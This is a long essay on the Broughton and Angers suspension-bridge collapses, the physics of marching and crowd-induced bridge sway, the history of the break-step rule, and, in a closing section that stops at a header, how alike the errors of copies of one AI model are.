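Nobody had tested the chains at Broughton, though Hodgkinson had asked for it. The Angers bridge had passed its acceptance tests, which were required before the owner took over a new bridge. According to the Association, the court heard the case quickly in 1851 because public feeling was strong, and it never clearly established who was responsible. The engineers escaped blame because the bridge met its specification and had passed its tests.

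That is a fair answer to whether Chaley and Bordillon had delivered the bridge they promised in 1838, but it has little bearing on the bridge's condition in 1850. The tests had pulled on new wire in fresh lime, and the rust came afterwards. Someone could have repeated them every few years. With cables this badly rusted, a repeat might well have brought the bridge down, but with nobody on it. There was no other way to discover the damage, because the specification had evidently accepted an anchorage that hid the most vulnerable part of the cable from everyone, including the people who had to maintain it. Later French engineers learned from this and left the cable visible along its whole length.

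The court's indecision is also hard to reconcile with Duban's memoir, in which Simonet "alone" was held responsible. Duban may have meant the army's opinion rather than a court's finding. If so, soldiers blamed the officer who had probably given the right order, while the men who designed the anchorage went free.

The Association notes that the engineers were then much in demand for the new railways, and that Chaley had an international reputation. His Grand-Pont at Fribourg in Switzerland, with a span of 273 metres, was the longest bridge in the world. There is no evidence that any of this influenced the court. Chaley gave up suspension bridges after Angers and turned to harbour works, notably at Nantes.

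## When does walking in step endanger a bridge?

The two bridges were weak because of a rusted cable and a bad bolt. Whether marching could have brought down the weakened bridges depends on how hard the soldiers' feet pushed and how closely their rhythm matched a natural frequency of the deck. Nobody measured either in 1831 or 1850, but engineers have since measured the force of footsteps in laboratories, and most of a hanging chain's natural frequencies can be estimated from its shape.

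### How hard a column pushes

When a man walks, the force under his feet rises above his weight and falls below it with every step. Živanović, Pavic and Reynolds (2005), in *Vibration serviceability of footbridges under human-induced excitation*, reviewed about 200 works, including many measurements of this swing. At two steps a second, most experimenters put it near 0.4 of body weight each way, although one older design model used 0.257. A formula for the average of several data sets gives 0.39 at 120 steps a minute and 0.31 at 108. The estimates below use 0.4, so they probably overstate marching's effect a little. Drewry's soldiers weighed 0.08 tons each, which makes the swing about 0.032 tons, or 72 pounds, above and below each man's weight.

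If N men walk in step, their pushes add up to N times one man's push. If they walk at the same pace but with random timing, their pushes mostly cancel out.

To see how much is left, draw each man's push as an arrow of length 1 on a clock face, pointing to the moment in the cycle when his foot comes down. Laid end to end, the arrows lead from a starting point to a finishing point, and the distance R between the two is the size of the combined push. Men in step have arrows that all point the same way, so R = N. In general,

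R² = N + 2 × (the sum, over every pair of men, of the cosine of the angle between their arrows).

With random timing, each cosine is as likely to be negative as positive, so their sum averages zero. The average of R² is therefore N, and the typical push is √N times that of one man. Matsumoto and colleagues published this result in 1978. Barker (2005), in *Footbridge Pedestrian Vibration Limits*, confirmed it by averaging over every possible combination of timings. Three walkers had 1.73 times the effect of one, and a hundred had ten times the effect.

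The table applies the two rules to both bridges, using Drewry's weight per man for the French as well.

| | Men on the deck | Weight standing still | Swing if all are in step | Typical swing with random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broughton | 60 | 4.8 tons | 60 men's worth, 1.9 tons | about 8 men's worth, 0.25 tons |
| Angers | 483 | 38.6 tons | 483 men's worth, 15.5 tons | about 22 men's worth, 0.7 tons |

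Breaking step would therefore cut the push by a factor of about eight at Broughton and 22 at Angers, and this factor grows with the size of the column.

N is an upper limit, because people who try to move together never do so perfectly. Živanović and colleagues cite experiments in which the push per person fell as groups of jumpers or walkers grew, and measurements on two real footbridges where walkers pushed considerably less hard at resonance than people do on solid ground. √N is a typical value, and Barker warned that engineers who want the largest possible response still have to use N. But for sixty men with random timing, the chance that at any given moment they push as hard as thirty men in step is roughly one in three million.

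A column can also be partly in step. If a fifth of the men at Angers had kept time with one another while the rest walked at random, the whole column would have pushed about as hard as 99 men in step, with nearly all of the push coming from that fifth. More generally, if ρ is the correlation between any two men's pushes, the average of R² is N + N(N − 1)ρ. The shared part of the push grows with N and the independent part only with √N, so the shared part dominates in a large enough group even if the correlation is weak. The same is true of related errors made by copies of an AI model.

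People in real crowds differ in pace as well as timing. Matsumoto's group timed 505 people and found an average of about 2.0 steps a second with a standard deviation of 0.173, so about a third of them walked slower than 109 steps a minute or faster than 130. A lightly damped bridge responds strongly only to walkers whose pace is very close to its own rate. French design guidance, which *Lateral vibration of footbridges under crowd-loading* (2009) adapts for sideways forces, allows for this by treating a sparse crowd as equivalent to 8.6√(ζN) people in perfect step, where ζ is the damping ratio explained below. At a damping ratio of 1 per cent this is 0.86√N, slightly less than the simple rule gives. For a dense crowd the guidance uses 1.75√N, which would give about 38 for the 483 men at Angers, less than a twelfth of the figure for a column in step.

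### How fast the vibration grows

A swing of 1.9 tons is small beside a loaded bridge of 48 tons. It becomes dangerous only through resonance.

Barker gives a simple equation for the growth. Let a be the size of the vibration, F the swing in the push, K the stiffness of the deck (the force needed to move it by one unit of distance), and f its natural frequency. The damping ratio ζ is the deck's damping as a fraction of the amount that would stop it swinging at all. When the pushes arrive exactly at the natural frequency, the vibration grows at the rate

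da/dt = 2πf × (F/2K − ζa).

The first term in the brackets is the gain from the pushes and the second is the loss to damping. The vibration stops growing when they are equal, at a = (F/K) × 1/(2ζ). A steady push of the same size would move the deck by F/K, so resonance multiplies the effect of the push by 1/(2ζ), which is 50 at a damping ratio of 1 per cent. If the deck starts at rest, the vibration reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−2πζn) of its final size after n pushes. At 1 per cent damping, it reaches half its final size in eleven steps.

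Nobody measured the damping at Broughton. Živanović and colleagues report that engineers in the 1940s thought no bridge had a damping ratio below 1.6 per cent, because older structures had considerable friction. They also report that modern steel bridges regularly have 0.5 per cent or less. Tests in the 1970s on eight bridges with steel box girders gave values from 0.37 to 2.86 per cent. Broughton, with its plank deck and iron chains jointed every few feet, probably had more friction than any of these, but the table covers a wide range of damping ratios.

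The leading men needed about 57 steps to cross, and the bridge fell as they reached the far side. The push grew as more men stepped onto the bridge. If it grew evenly, the share of the final vibration reached after n steps is 1 − (1 − e^(−x))/x, where x = 2πζn.

| Damping ratio | Multiplier in the long run | Share reached in 57 steps if all the men were on the deck from the start | Share reached if the column filled the deck gradually | Multiplier when the leading men reached the far bank |
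|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 83% | 54% | 54 |
| 1% | 50 | 97% | 73% | 36 |
| 2% | 25 | over 99% | 86% | 22 |
| 4% | 12.5 | nearly 100% | 93% | 12 |

On these figures, half a minute was long enough for resonance to build up most of the bridge's motion. More time would have added much only if the damping was very low, so the Guardian had little reason to fear the extra length of the Menai crossing.

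Timing matters much more. For a cadence that is r times the natural frequency, the long-run multiplier is 1/√((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²). At 1 per cent damping, a cadence 5 per cent too slow cuts the multiplier from 50 to about 10, and one 10 per cent too slow cuts it to about 5. At 120 steps a minute, 5 per cent is only six steps a minute, so a column has to keep time quite precisely with the deck or find the deck's rhythm by feel.

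The men at Broughton may have done that when they "humoured" the bridge. Živanović and colleagues cite an earlier case, reported by the engineer Stevenson in 1821, on a bridge for foot passengers and led horses. Three or four people were amused to feel the bridge vibrate and tried to make it move more, and one of its chains broke. By the arithmetic above, four people can't have pushed very hard, so either they kept excellent time or the chain was very weak.

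### Did the cadence match the bridge?

The textbook explanation is that the soldiers' cadence happened to match the bridge's natural frequency. A chain's span and sag are enough to test part of this explanation.

A light deck with no stiffening hangs from its chains like washing on a line, and waves run along it as they do along a stretched string. The speed of a wave is the square root of the pull in the chain divided by the mass carried per foot. For a chain of span L and sag d, the horizontal pull is the load per foot multiplied by L²/8d. When one is divided by the other, the mass cancels, and a wave turns out to cross the span in a time that depends only on the sag. The natural frequency of the motion in which one complete wave fits the span, so that one half of the deck rises while the other half falls, is

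f = √(g/8d),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a sag of 12½ feet, Broughton's frequency works out at 0.57 cycles a second, or 34 a minute. Adding soldiers doesn't change it, because their weight tightens the chain in the same proportion as it loads it.

Other motions divide the span into more sections that move up and down alternately. If the chain does not stretch and its ends stay put, the standard theory of hanging cables gives these values for Broughton:

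| Sections moving alternately up and down | Natural frequency, cycles a minute |
|---|---|
| 2 | 34 |
| 3 | 49 |
| 4 | 68 |
| 5 | 84 |
| 6 | 102 |
| 7 | 118 |

British drill of the period set the quick march at about 108 steps a minute, and the riflemen probably took between 100 and 120, even while whistling. That is two to three times as fast as the bridge's slowest natural motions. Only the motions with six or seven sections come close to the marching pace.

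A column in step can barely excite motions in which the deck moves in sections. If there are six sections, three go down while three come up. Men in step along the whole deck push down on all six at once, adding energy to the falling sections and taking it from the rising ones, so the effects cancel. They also cancel with an odd number of sections. A chain of fixed length can't dip everywhere, so the area swept by the falling sections must equal the area swept by the rising ones, and an even push over the whole deck does no net work.

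The cancellation is incomplete while the column is still moving onto the bridge, because the men may cover one section before they reach the section that offsets it. Even then, the unbalanced push from sixty men in the six-section motion never exceeds that of about six men, and sixty men walking at random would push almost as hard. At the natural frequencies that a chain's sag determines, marching in step adds very little to the push once the column fills the span.

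In the remaining motion, the whole deck goes up and down together. A column in step drives this motion best, and because it stretches the chains and pulls harder on the anchorages, it is also the motion most likely to break a bolt. Its frequency depends on how far the chains stretch under the bridge's own weight. A weight that stretches its spring by a distance s bounces at √(g/s)/(2π) cycles a second.

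Under Drewry's loads, four iron rods two inches thick would stretch enough to lower the deck by one to two inches, depending on the length of the back-stays, which nobody recorded. The deck would then have bounced at roughly 130 to 190 cycles a minute, somewhat faster than any march. If the joints and towers gave as well, the deck would have bounced more slowly. It would have had to settle three inches to bounce at 108 cycles a minute. That is possible in a bridge with a joint every four and a half feet, but there is no evidence that it did.

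### What the marching added to the pull on the bolt

Without resonance, a 1.9-ton swing in the load adds about 3 tons of pull at each end of the bridge, by Drewry's factor of 1.55. That is 1½ tons per bolt if there were two bolts at each end. If the deck naturally bounced at 130 to 190 cycles a minute and the soldiers marched at 100 to 120 steps a minute, the bouncing would have multiplied this pull by between 1.4 and 6, so the marching would have added roughly two to nine tons to each bolt.

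Drewry's own figure of 30 tons is hard to believe, for a reason unrelated to natural frequencies. Chains pull harder on their anchorages only when they hold up more load, and a deck of fixed weight loads its chains more only while it accelerates upwards. Thirty tons on each of two bolts means 60 tons at each end, which implies about 39 tons of extra load. The bridge weighed 48 tons with the men on it, so the whole deck would have had to accelerate at about eight-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity. At 108 steps a minute, it would have risen and fallen nearly two and a half inches either side of its resting level with every step. At the top of each bounce, the men would have felt only a fifth of their weight under their feet. That seems unlikely, since the riflemen were whistling on the bridge.

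The reading with four bolts at each end is less plausible. It needs about 50 tons on each bolt, which requires an acceleration of 2.7 times gravity, and the deck would have dropped away from under the soldiers. These figures are averages over the deck. A bolt might have taken much more than its share if one side bounced harder than the other, or if a chain went slack and then jerked tight.

Each of two bolts already carried 37 tons, and another two to nine tons on either would have broken it if it had only 57 to 67 per cent of the strength of good iron. This range is narrower than Drewry's method allows, and it suggests that bad metal was a larger cause than the marching. The estimate assumes two bolts at each end rather than four, a deck that moved as one piece, ordinary wrought iron, men who pushed down as modern walkers do on a solid floor, and a cadence near 108 steps a minute. Any of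 these assumptions could be wrong. If the joints were loose enough to lower the deck's bounce frequency to the marching cadence, the multipliers in the earlier table apply. The multiplier of about 20 that Drewry's 30 tons requires would then have been possible, but only with damping of about 2 per cent or less and almost perfect timing.

The bridge at Angers is harder to analyse because the accounts used here don't give the sag of its cables. If the sag was between a tenth and a fifteenth of the 102-metre span, the one-wave motion had a frequency of 21 to 26 cycles a minute, and a march at 100 to 120 steps a minute would have matched only motions with about eight to eleven sections. The argument that the men's steps made the deck resonate up and down is therefore even weaker for Angers than for Broughton.

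But the survivors at Angers described a deck that tipped from side to side. A walker leans left on one step and right on the next, so his sideways push repeats only every two steps, or 50 to 60 times a minute. A deck also tilts faster than it bounces, because much of its weight lies closer to the centre line than the cables do. If the weight was spread evenly and the cables ran along the edges, the deck would have tilted 1.7 times as fast as it bounced. The motion with three sections would then have tilted at about 52 to 63 cycles a minute, close to the rhythm of men walking at their own pace. Since the sag is unmeasured, this may be chance, but the match makes it easier to see how men out of step might have mattered.

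### The Millennium Bridge

The Angers commission thought the deck had put the men back in step without anyone intending it. There was little evidence to test this idea for 150 years, until London opened the Millennium Bridge, a very flat suspension footbridge across the Thames, on 10 June 2000. As the crowd grew, the deck began to sway sideways, and people steadied themselves and swayed with it. The authorities closed the bridge two days later.

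Arup, the engineering firm that designed London's Millennium Bridge, tested it with controlled numbers of walkers, up to 275 at once. With few walkers the deck stayed almost still, but above a critical number the sway grew quickly. The mathematician Steven Strogatz and colleagues offered an explanation in *Nature* in 2005. In their model, each walker has a slightly different preferred pace. When the bridge sways, it shifts the timing of each walker's steps, and larger sways shift it more. The walkers' combined sideways pushes drive the bridge.

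With few people on the deck, the bridge's nudges are too weak to overcome the differences in the walkers' pace, and their pushes mostly cancel, as in the √N rule. Above the critical number, a slight sway brings the walkers whose pace is closest to the bridge's into step. Their pushes add in proportion to their number, which increases the sway and brings more walkers into step, so synchrony and sway appear together. *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (2008) reduces a version of this model to a few equations and treats the bridge as a dramatic example of the synchronization that also occurs among heart cells and neurons.

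This is close to what the commissioners wrote in 1850, and it became the standard account. *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* still attributes the sway to walkers who subconsciously lock their steps to the deck. But some early observations didn't fit this account. *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016) notes that walkers on the bridge repeatedly fell into and out of time with the deck.

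### Keeping balance without keeping step

Four days after the opening, the physicist Brian Josephson wrote that the problem had "little to do with crowds walking in step". He compared it to several people standing up at once in a small boat, where each person's effort to stay upright makes the rocking worse.

John Macdonald, an engineer at the University of Bristol, modelled how walkers make bridges sway in his 2009 paper *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians*. He treated a walker seen from the front as an upside-down pendulum, a weight on top of a leg that would topple sideways if the next foot landed in the wrong place. People keep their balance mainly by choosing where to put that foot, and hardly at all by changing when they put it down. Macdonald assumed that walkers balance the same way on a swaying deck as on a pavement. Averaged over many steps, such walkers can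 feed energy into the sway without changing when they step.

*Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) explains one part of the effect with two walkers who are mirror images of each other. One stands on the left foot while the other stands on the right, so their sideways pushes on the deck are equal and opposite. If the deck slides a little to the left, one walker's leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans more and pushes harder. The pushes no longer cancel, and on average the net push is in the direction the deck is already moving.

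Engineers call this negative damping, because these walkers add energy to the vibration. If the bridge's own damping is c₀ and each walker changes it on average by σ, which is usually negative, the total with N walkers is c₀ + Nσ. The sway starts to grow by itself when the total falls below zero, which happens once N exceeds −c₀/σ. For the Millennium Bridge, Belykh and colleagues used a c₀ of 29,251 newton-seconds per metre, a damping ratio of about 2 per cent. If each walker took away 200, for example, the sway would die away more slowly with each person up to the 146th, and the 147th would make it grow.

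The ordinary footfalls of N people walking out of step partly cancel, so their combined force grows like √N. But each person also reacts to the deck's movement, and that reaction follows the movement whichever foot is down. Because everyone reacts to the same movement, the reactions add up on average like N, even if no two people step together.

Belykh and colleagues simulated three kinds of walker, adding walkers to the bridge one by one. One kind could not change the timing of its steps, another could change it weakly, and the third readily fell into time with the deck. In every case the large sway began when the total damping reached zero. Walkers that could synchronise did so afterwards, as the sway grew. Earlier simulations, which Emily Conover covered for Science News in *Why the wiggle in a crowd's walk can put a wobble in a bridge*, showed a similar order of events. Previous studies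 had often put a fixed crowd on a simulated bridge and waited for the motion to settle, which makes it hard to tell whether the sway or the synchrony came first.

The simulations show only that the balance mechanism is sufficient, given the assumed rules for walking. Measurements are needed to establish whether it operates on real bridges. Perhaps the most telling come from the Millennium Bridge, where the walkers' vertical pushes were random while their sideways pushes followed the deck. People walking in step would have matched in both. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, crowds leaving a balloon festival set off two sideways motions at once, neither at a frequency that matched the average pace. *A novel experimental setup for the identification of human actions* (Bocian, Macdonald and colleagues, 2015) describes laboratory tests in which people on a moving surface pushed at the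 surface's frequency while generally walking at a different one.

Belykh and colleagues also list some thirty bridges that have swayed under walkers, and for most of them they found no evidence of synchrony. But nobody seems to have recorded when people's feet came down on most of these bridges, so this is weaker support than it looks. The evidence from the others is mixed. At the Toda Park Bridge in Japan, an analysis of video put at most 20 per cent of the crowd in step. At Maple Valley, another Japanese bridge, sensors on walkers' waists detected people matching the bridge's frequency for a time. On the Simone de Beauvoir footbridge in Paris, where testers asked people to walk in step, the deck swayed three centimetres with 20 people synchronised and six with 60. Synchrony clearly makes a sway larger, though tripling the number of people in step only doubled it in that test.

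The balance account also has a weak point, because its result depends on whether a walker judges sideways speed relative to the moving deck or to the fixed surroundings. In the simulations shown by Belykh and colleagues, a walker who used the surroundings increased the sway, and one who used the deck reduced it. Treadmill experiments with virtual reality give some support to the idea that walkers use the surroundings, but Belykh and colleagues concede that the evidence is limited and that a real crowd may contain both kinds of walker. They call the textbook version of the rival theory "wildly inaccurate". One of them, Allan McRobie, also co-wrote the 2005 paper.

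### Which account fits Angers?

Belykh and colleagues include Angers in their list, quoting the commission's view that the bridge's movement "involuntarily gave the soldier a certain cadence". This explanation matches Strogatz's, but the testimony behind it fits the balance account better. Men testified that they walked as if drunk, which describes a struggle to stay upright. The commissioners inferred that the men's feet came down together.

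This explanation also fits how the motion started. The wind had set the deck swaying before the battalion stepped onto it, so the men did not have to start the sway, only weaken the damping that was limiting it. Under a steady disturbance, the size of a vibration at resonance is inversely proportional to the damping. If the men cancelled half of the deck's damping, the same wind would have produced twice the sway, and if they cancelled nine-tenths, ten times the sway. This would help explain why the swaying grew well before the men reached any critical number, although the extra wind they caught may explain it equally well.

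Some of the soldiers may still have begun stepping in time with the deck later, as the commission thought. A deck that is already moving a good deal pushes hard on every walker, and in the simulations the walkers who could step in time with the bridge did so once the sway was large. By the time one soldier saw another fall over, the sway was much larger than on most footbridges that engineers have studied, so the simplest model, which assumes small movements, no longer applies. Simonet also described the floor rising and falling, which a theory of purely sideways motion does not cover.

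Belykh and colleagues also ask people to look again at the famous film of the Millennium Bridge, in which dozens of people seem to rock in time with the deck. Their heads and shoulders move together, as they would in any crowd trying to balance on the same swaying floor, but the walkers' very different speeds suggest that their feet were not in step. The soldiers at Angers would have seen much the same thing, a mass of men leaning one way and then the other. From inside the column, it would have been very hard to tell whether the men were stepping together or only lurching together.

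## Where did the order to break step come from, and does it work?

Most popular accounts of the Broughton collapse end with the British Army ordering its troops to break step on bridges. Examples include Amusing Planet's *Marching Soldiers And Collapsing Bridges* (2023) and War History Online's *The British Army stopped walking in-step on bridges because of an incident*. We Are The Mighty, a website about military life, describes a standing order in force since 1831. It treats the danger as an urban legend that made it into regulations, but assumes the regulation exists.

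None of them quotes the order. Grace's Guide reprints 1831 newspaper reports of the accident but gives no source for the order. Writers who cite a source usually cite the 1975 Manchester Evening News article or the 1993 edition of Martin Braun's *Differential Equations and Their Applications*. Braun's mathematics textbook can show why such an order would be sensible, but it is poor evidence that anyone issued one 162 years earlier.

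An instruction to the whole army in 1831 would normally have gone out as a general order from Horse Guards, the commander-in-chief's headquarters in London. A lasting instruction would naturally have gone into the drill book, which the army revised in 1833. None of the sources here that repeat the story cites either, so for now the 1831 order is known only from tradition.

There is also some evidence against it. Drewry finished his book in September 1832, seventeen months after the accident. He discussed the military uses of suspension bridges, cited Broughton as a warning about marching troops, and advised how many men should be "permitted" to cross a bridge in step. That is odd advice if the army had already forbidden it. As a civilian, he may not have known of an order, though he would probably have heard of one that every regiment was obeying.

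The practice could have spread without any order. Breaking step was already an ordinary command, so officers who had heard about Broughton could have begun using it at bridges. Later writers may have described that habit as an order and dated it to the accident.

### Earlier rules about numbers and pace

Older rules for taking troops over bridges dealt with crowding. In *An Essay on the principles and construction of military bridges*, first published in 1816, Sir Howard Douglas gave instructions for crossing a pontoon bridge, a roadway laid over a line of anchored boats. He wrote that no carriages or horses should cross together with infantry, that cavalrymen should dismount, and that cattle should cross one at a time because they press on each other so much that they might destroy the bridge. The passage does not mention marching in step.

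Drewry did discuss step, and he gave two reasons why marching men strain a bridge more than their weight alone would. Each man has to push himself along, and at a quick pace this push comes as a shock at every step. The steps also set the chains moving, so the weight of the chains adds to the strain. He thought that if the steps happened to "chime in with the undulations of the chains", the strain could far exceed what the men's weight would produce.

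He knew of no large experiments from which to calculate the effect, so he offered what he thought were safe assumptions. Men in step at 3 to 3½ miles an hour would strain a bridge at least as much as twice their weight at rest, and the strain would increase much faster than their speed.

At thirty inches a step, that speed is 106 to 123 steps a minute, an ordinary quick march. On a rigid floor, the push of men in step peaks at about 1.4 times their weight. For Drewry's doubling, the bridge would have to multiply the rhythmic part, the 0.4 above their weight, by two and a half, which is a modest amount of resonance. The doubling is also far less than the ninefold strain implied by his own figure of 30 extra tons on the Broughton bolt, so he may not have fully trusted that figure as a guide to other bridges.

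He advised that no more than a sixth of the infantry that would fill a bridge should cross it in step, and then only slowly. At the crowd density he used elsewhere, a sixth of a full load was about 218 men at Broughton and about 650 at Angers, so his rule would have let both the sixty riflemen and the French battalion cross slowly in step. The limit at Broughton falls to about sixty only if he meant men in open ranks.

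The slow pace was probably the more useful half of the order. If the Broughton deck bounced as a whole at 130 to 190 cycles a minute, as its dimensions suggest, a slower march would have moved the cadence further from that rate. Men also push less hard when they walk slowly.

### The French custom and the French regulation

In France, direct evidence of the practice predates any of a regulation. According to the commission's report in the P.C.M. bulletin, the toll-keeper at Angers advised Simonet to break step "suivant l'usage" (according to custom). Simonet also called it usual in his letter. By April 1850, then, breaking step on a suspension bridge was a custom that the people running the bridge expected soldiers to know. Neither the commission nor Simonet indicated how old the custom was or whether the Broughton collapse had influenced it.

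A regulation came later, but its date is uncertain. Duban wrote that troops had broken step on bridges ever since the disaster. In 1937 Renaud said that since 1850 military regulations had required commanders, in the most formal terms, to have their men break step when approaching a bridge or similar structure. According to the Musée du Génie's *Angers*, the regulations on close-order drill "more explicitly" prescribed walking without cadence before a bridge. None of the three gives a title, date or article number for a regulation.

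They also disagree about whether there was an earlier rule. "More explicitly" implies that there was a vaguer one, but Duban wrote that there was none and Renaud that there was no precise one. Renaud is a good source for 1937, when he was describing a rule in force, but a poor one for 1850, because in the same sentence he wrongly said that the battalion had been marching in step.

### Notices on bridges

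Živanović and colleagues report that after Broughton, notices warning troops to break step went up on numerous bridges, including the railway suspension bridge at Niagara Falls. The Niagara notice threatened a fine of 50 to 100 dollars for marching in rank and file, to music, or in regular step. It also barred bands from playing on the bridge unless they were seated in wagons or carriages. Whoever wrote it understood that a band can bring people into step without an officer's order.

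Albert Bridge in London, which opened in 1873, still has a sign instructing all troops to break step when marching over it. The bridge also vibrates when large numbers of people walk across, according to Amusing Planet, but an ordinary crowd has nobody to order it to break step.

Unlike a custom, a notice can reach an officer who has never heard of the danger. Toll-keepers did the same job in person and could also judge the weather and the size of the column. But a notice is weak evidence that a bridge ever came close to failing, because putting one up costs almost nothing and owners are reluctant to remove one.

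### What breaking step can reduce

No one has run a controlled test of the rule. The record of accidents since 1850 can't show whether it works either, because engineers were making decks heavier and stiffer while armies were adopting the rule. We can only infer the answer from the forces involved.

Breaking step reduces only the part of the load that depends on timing. By the √N rule, it cuts the rhythmic push of sixty men to about an eighth, but it doesn't change their weight.

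At Broughton, marching in step probably added between two and nine tons to the pull on each of two bolts. One soldier standing still added about 0.06 tons, so the marching loaded each bolt as much as another 32 to 145 men standing on the deck would have. If the riflemen had broken step, the bolt that broke would probably have held that day. It might then have broken under a crowd of one or two hundred people, not marching, unless it had already survived such crowds. If it had, either the marching did more than this estimate allows or the bolt had weakened since. Drewry's figure of 30 tons would raise the equivalent to nearly five hundred extra men and make breaking step correspondingly more useful.

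The rule works only if someone knows it and has the authority to apply it. At Broughton, three officers were walking at the head of the column while the men whistled behind them, and any of the three could have stopped the whistling if he had known why it mattered.

The officer at Angers knew to order his men to break step, and he did. The order failed because men who break step walk naturally, and on a swaying deck people naturally move with the deck. The wind had already set this deck swaying, and men struggling for balance can add to a sway even when they are out of step. The bridge also had a rusted cable, which no order about step could strengthen.

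The toll-keeper had also advised Simonet to keep the sections apart, which the popular version of the story leaves out. Keeping them apart could have helped more than breaking step. Sending a quarter of the men across at a time would have reduced their weight on the cables, the area they exposed to the wind and any loss of damping they caused to a quarter. It works whether the men are in step, out of step or lurching about. It is slower, and the battalion was wet and expected at a review, which may be why there were nearly five men to every metre of deck.

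A precaution can also reassure people more than it should. Simonet had done what custom required, which may have made him readier to lead his men onto a bridge that was creaking in the wind even while empty. This is a guess, because no testimony shows how he weighed the risk. But the rule dealt only with marching and gave him no way to judge whether the bridge was fit to cross.

### Great Yarmouth, 1845

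On 2 May 1845, five years before Angers, a suspension bridge over the River Bure at Great Yarmouth, Norfolk, collapsed and 79 people died, although no one was marching on it. At least 300 people, many of them children, had crowded onto one footway to watch a clown from a travelling circus, who was advertised as sailing up the river in a washtub drawn by four geese.

Each section of the chain on that side had two iron bars. People in the crowd saw one bar break, but nobody cleared the bridge. The second bar carried the whole load for about five minutes and then broke too. That side of the deck fell into the water while the other chain held up the opposite edge. Fifty-nine of the dead were children, some crushed against the railing by the people behind them.

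The iron was bad here too. William Thorold, an engineer who examined the wreckage the next day, found that the weld in the first bar had joined only a twentieth of the surfaces it should have. James Walker, the engineer the government sent to investigate, found that the weld in the second bar had joined about a third. The architect had asked for good iron but not for anyone to test it. The owners had also widened the deck the year before.

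Crowds two or three times as large had stood on the bridge safely, but they had spread their weight over both chains. This time the clown drew everyone to the same side. He acted as a common source, although the spectators shared a location rather than a rhythm. Even at a hundred pounds each, 300 people would have weighed about 13 tons, three-quarters as much as the original deck, and one chain carried nearly all of the crowd's weight.

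A limit on numbers would have helped them, and so would a toll-keeper ready to empty the bridge when the first bar broke, but no order about step could have. A similar bridge at Montrose, in Scotland, had already failed when a crowd gathered on it to watch a boat race.

### Changing the bridge instead

Engineers could also design bridges whose safety depended less on how people behaved. In 1832, before the collapses at Great Yarmouth and Angers, Drewry argued that the bolts holding the chains at the anchorage should be stronger than seemed necessary. There were so few of them that making them thin saved almost nothing. They lay in the ground or in damp tunnels, where iron was more likely to deteriorate and harder to inspect. If one failed, it would damage the whole bridge and perhaps destroy it. The Angers bridge failed in such a place eighteen years later.

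Testing a bridge when it was new did not protect it against later rust. Drewry put the French government's proof load at about 41 pounds per square foot of deck (he printed "square inch", an obvious slip). If the builders at Angers used that standard, the new bridge carried about 144 tons in its tests, nearly four times the weight of the men on it in 1850. Twelve years of rust used up that margin. Inspectors could find such rust before a collapse only when French engineers left the anchored cable open to view, as Résal described.

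The larger reaction was to stop building suspension bridges. According to the Archives départementales de Maine-et-Loire, the Angers collapse halted their construction in France and continental Europe. The Musée du Génie says they fell out of favour for several decades, and blames the English accidents as well as Angers. Angers replaced its bridge with one of five stone spans. The new bridge was safe for marching soldiers, but the city gave up the long, cheap spans that had made suspension bridges attractive.

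By the time French builders returned to suspension bridges, the engineer Ferdinand Arnodin had changed the cables from bundles of parallel wires to layers of wire twisted in alternate directions, which grip one another. If a wire breaks, friction from its neighbours lets it carry load again a short distance from the break.

Stiffening the deck was a way to reduce the motion itself. After the Great Yarmouth bridge collapsed, the engineer James Meadows Rendel called it "a mere toy" and thought a suspension bridge in such a place needed a truss, a rigid framework of triangles, to stiffen its deck. A stiff deck spreads a crowd's weight along more of the chain and raises the bridge's natural frequencies. But builders judged stiffness mostly by eye. Drewry wrote that a footbridge at Bath vibrated a great deal even though its braced parapets formed a framework of considerable strength.

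Engineers took much longer to include dynamic loads in their calculations for suspension bridges. The Musée du Génie quotes the 1922 edition of Résal's lectures at the French state school of bridge engineering, published 72 years after the Angers collapse. In it, Résal wrote that engineers might come to allow for the dynamic effect of moving loads and wind when setting safety limits for suspension bridges, as they already did for rolled steel structures.

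The table gives a judgement of how each measure would have fared in the three collapses.

| Measure | Broughton, 1831 | Angers, 1850 | Great Yarmouth, 1845 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking step | Probably enough on the day | Ordered, and not enough | Irrelevant |
| Fewer people at once | Probably enough on the day | Probably the best chance on the day | Enough |
| Testing or inspecting the iron | Likely to find the weak bolt | Likely to find the rust, if the anchorage was open | Likely to find the bad welds |
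| A stiffer deck | Less vibration on a bad bolt | Less sway on a rusted cable | Some help in sharing the load |

Inspection is the only measure that addresses the weakness in all three bridges, but unlike the others, it requires continued funding.

Modern footbridge codes assume that people will walk as they like. The Eurocodes, the design standards used across most of Europe, require a comfort check if the deck's lowest natural frequency is below 5 cycles a second up and down, or below 2.5 from side to side. Both limits are well above ordinary walking rates, which are about 2 steps a second and one sideways push a second. A designer can stiffen the deck until its frequencies are above the limits, or calculate how far it will move and add dampers if it moves too much. For that calculation, the French guidance represents the crowd as an equivalent number of people in perfect step, which already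 allows for some people being in step by chance.

A column of soldiers doesn't fit that calculation, because nearly all of them are in step. Under European guidance on footbridge vibration, designers should therefore consider processions and marching soldiers separately from the ordinary traffic classes. On a light footbridge where nobody has done this, the safeguard still depends on an officer remembering to give the order to break step.

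## How alike do copies of one AI model behave?

Soldiers need a drum or a moving deck to bring them into step, but copies of an AI model can act alike without communicating because they have the same weights. How similarly they act depends on what else they have in common, and researchers have begun to measure that similarity in the last two years.

### What copies share and what differs

Besides the weights, copies often share a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator puts in front of every conversation. A bank that uses a model to answer customers might write one prompt for all its copies, and a mistake in it would affect every customer. When a company replaces the weights or edits the system prompt, it changes every copy at about the same time.

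Copies receive different inputs, and sampling adds some variety even when the inputs are the same. Tools add more, because two copies that search the web an hour apart may get different pages. After a few such steps, copies that began with the same task can be in quite different situations.

Operators sometimes share the random part too. A program that samples tokens gets its random numbers from a generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether one model's errors on different questions tend to occur together. They did when all the questions in one pass through the test shared a seed, or shared a prompt that opened with the same few worked examples, but not when Ali drew each answer independently. Copies working on unrelated problems can therefore make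 errors together because of the examples at the top of their prompt.

### How many copies fail at once
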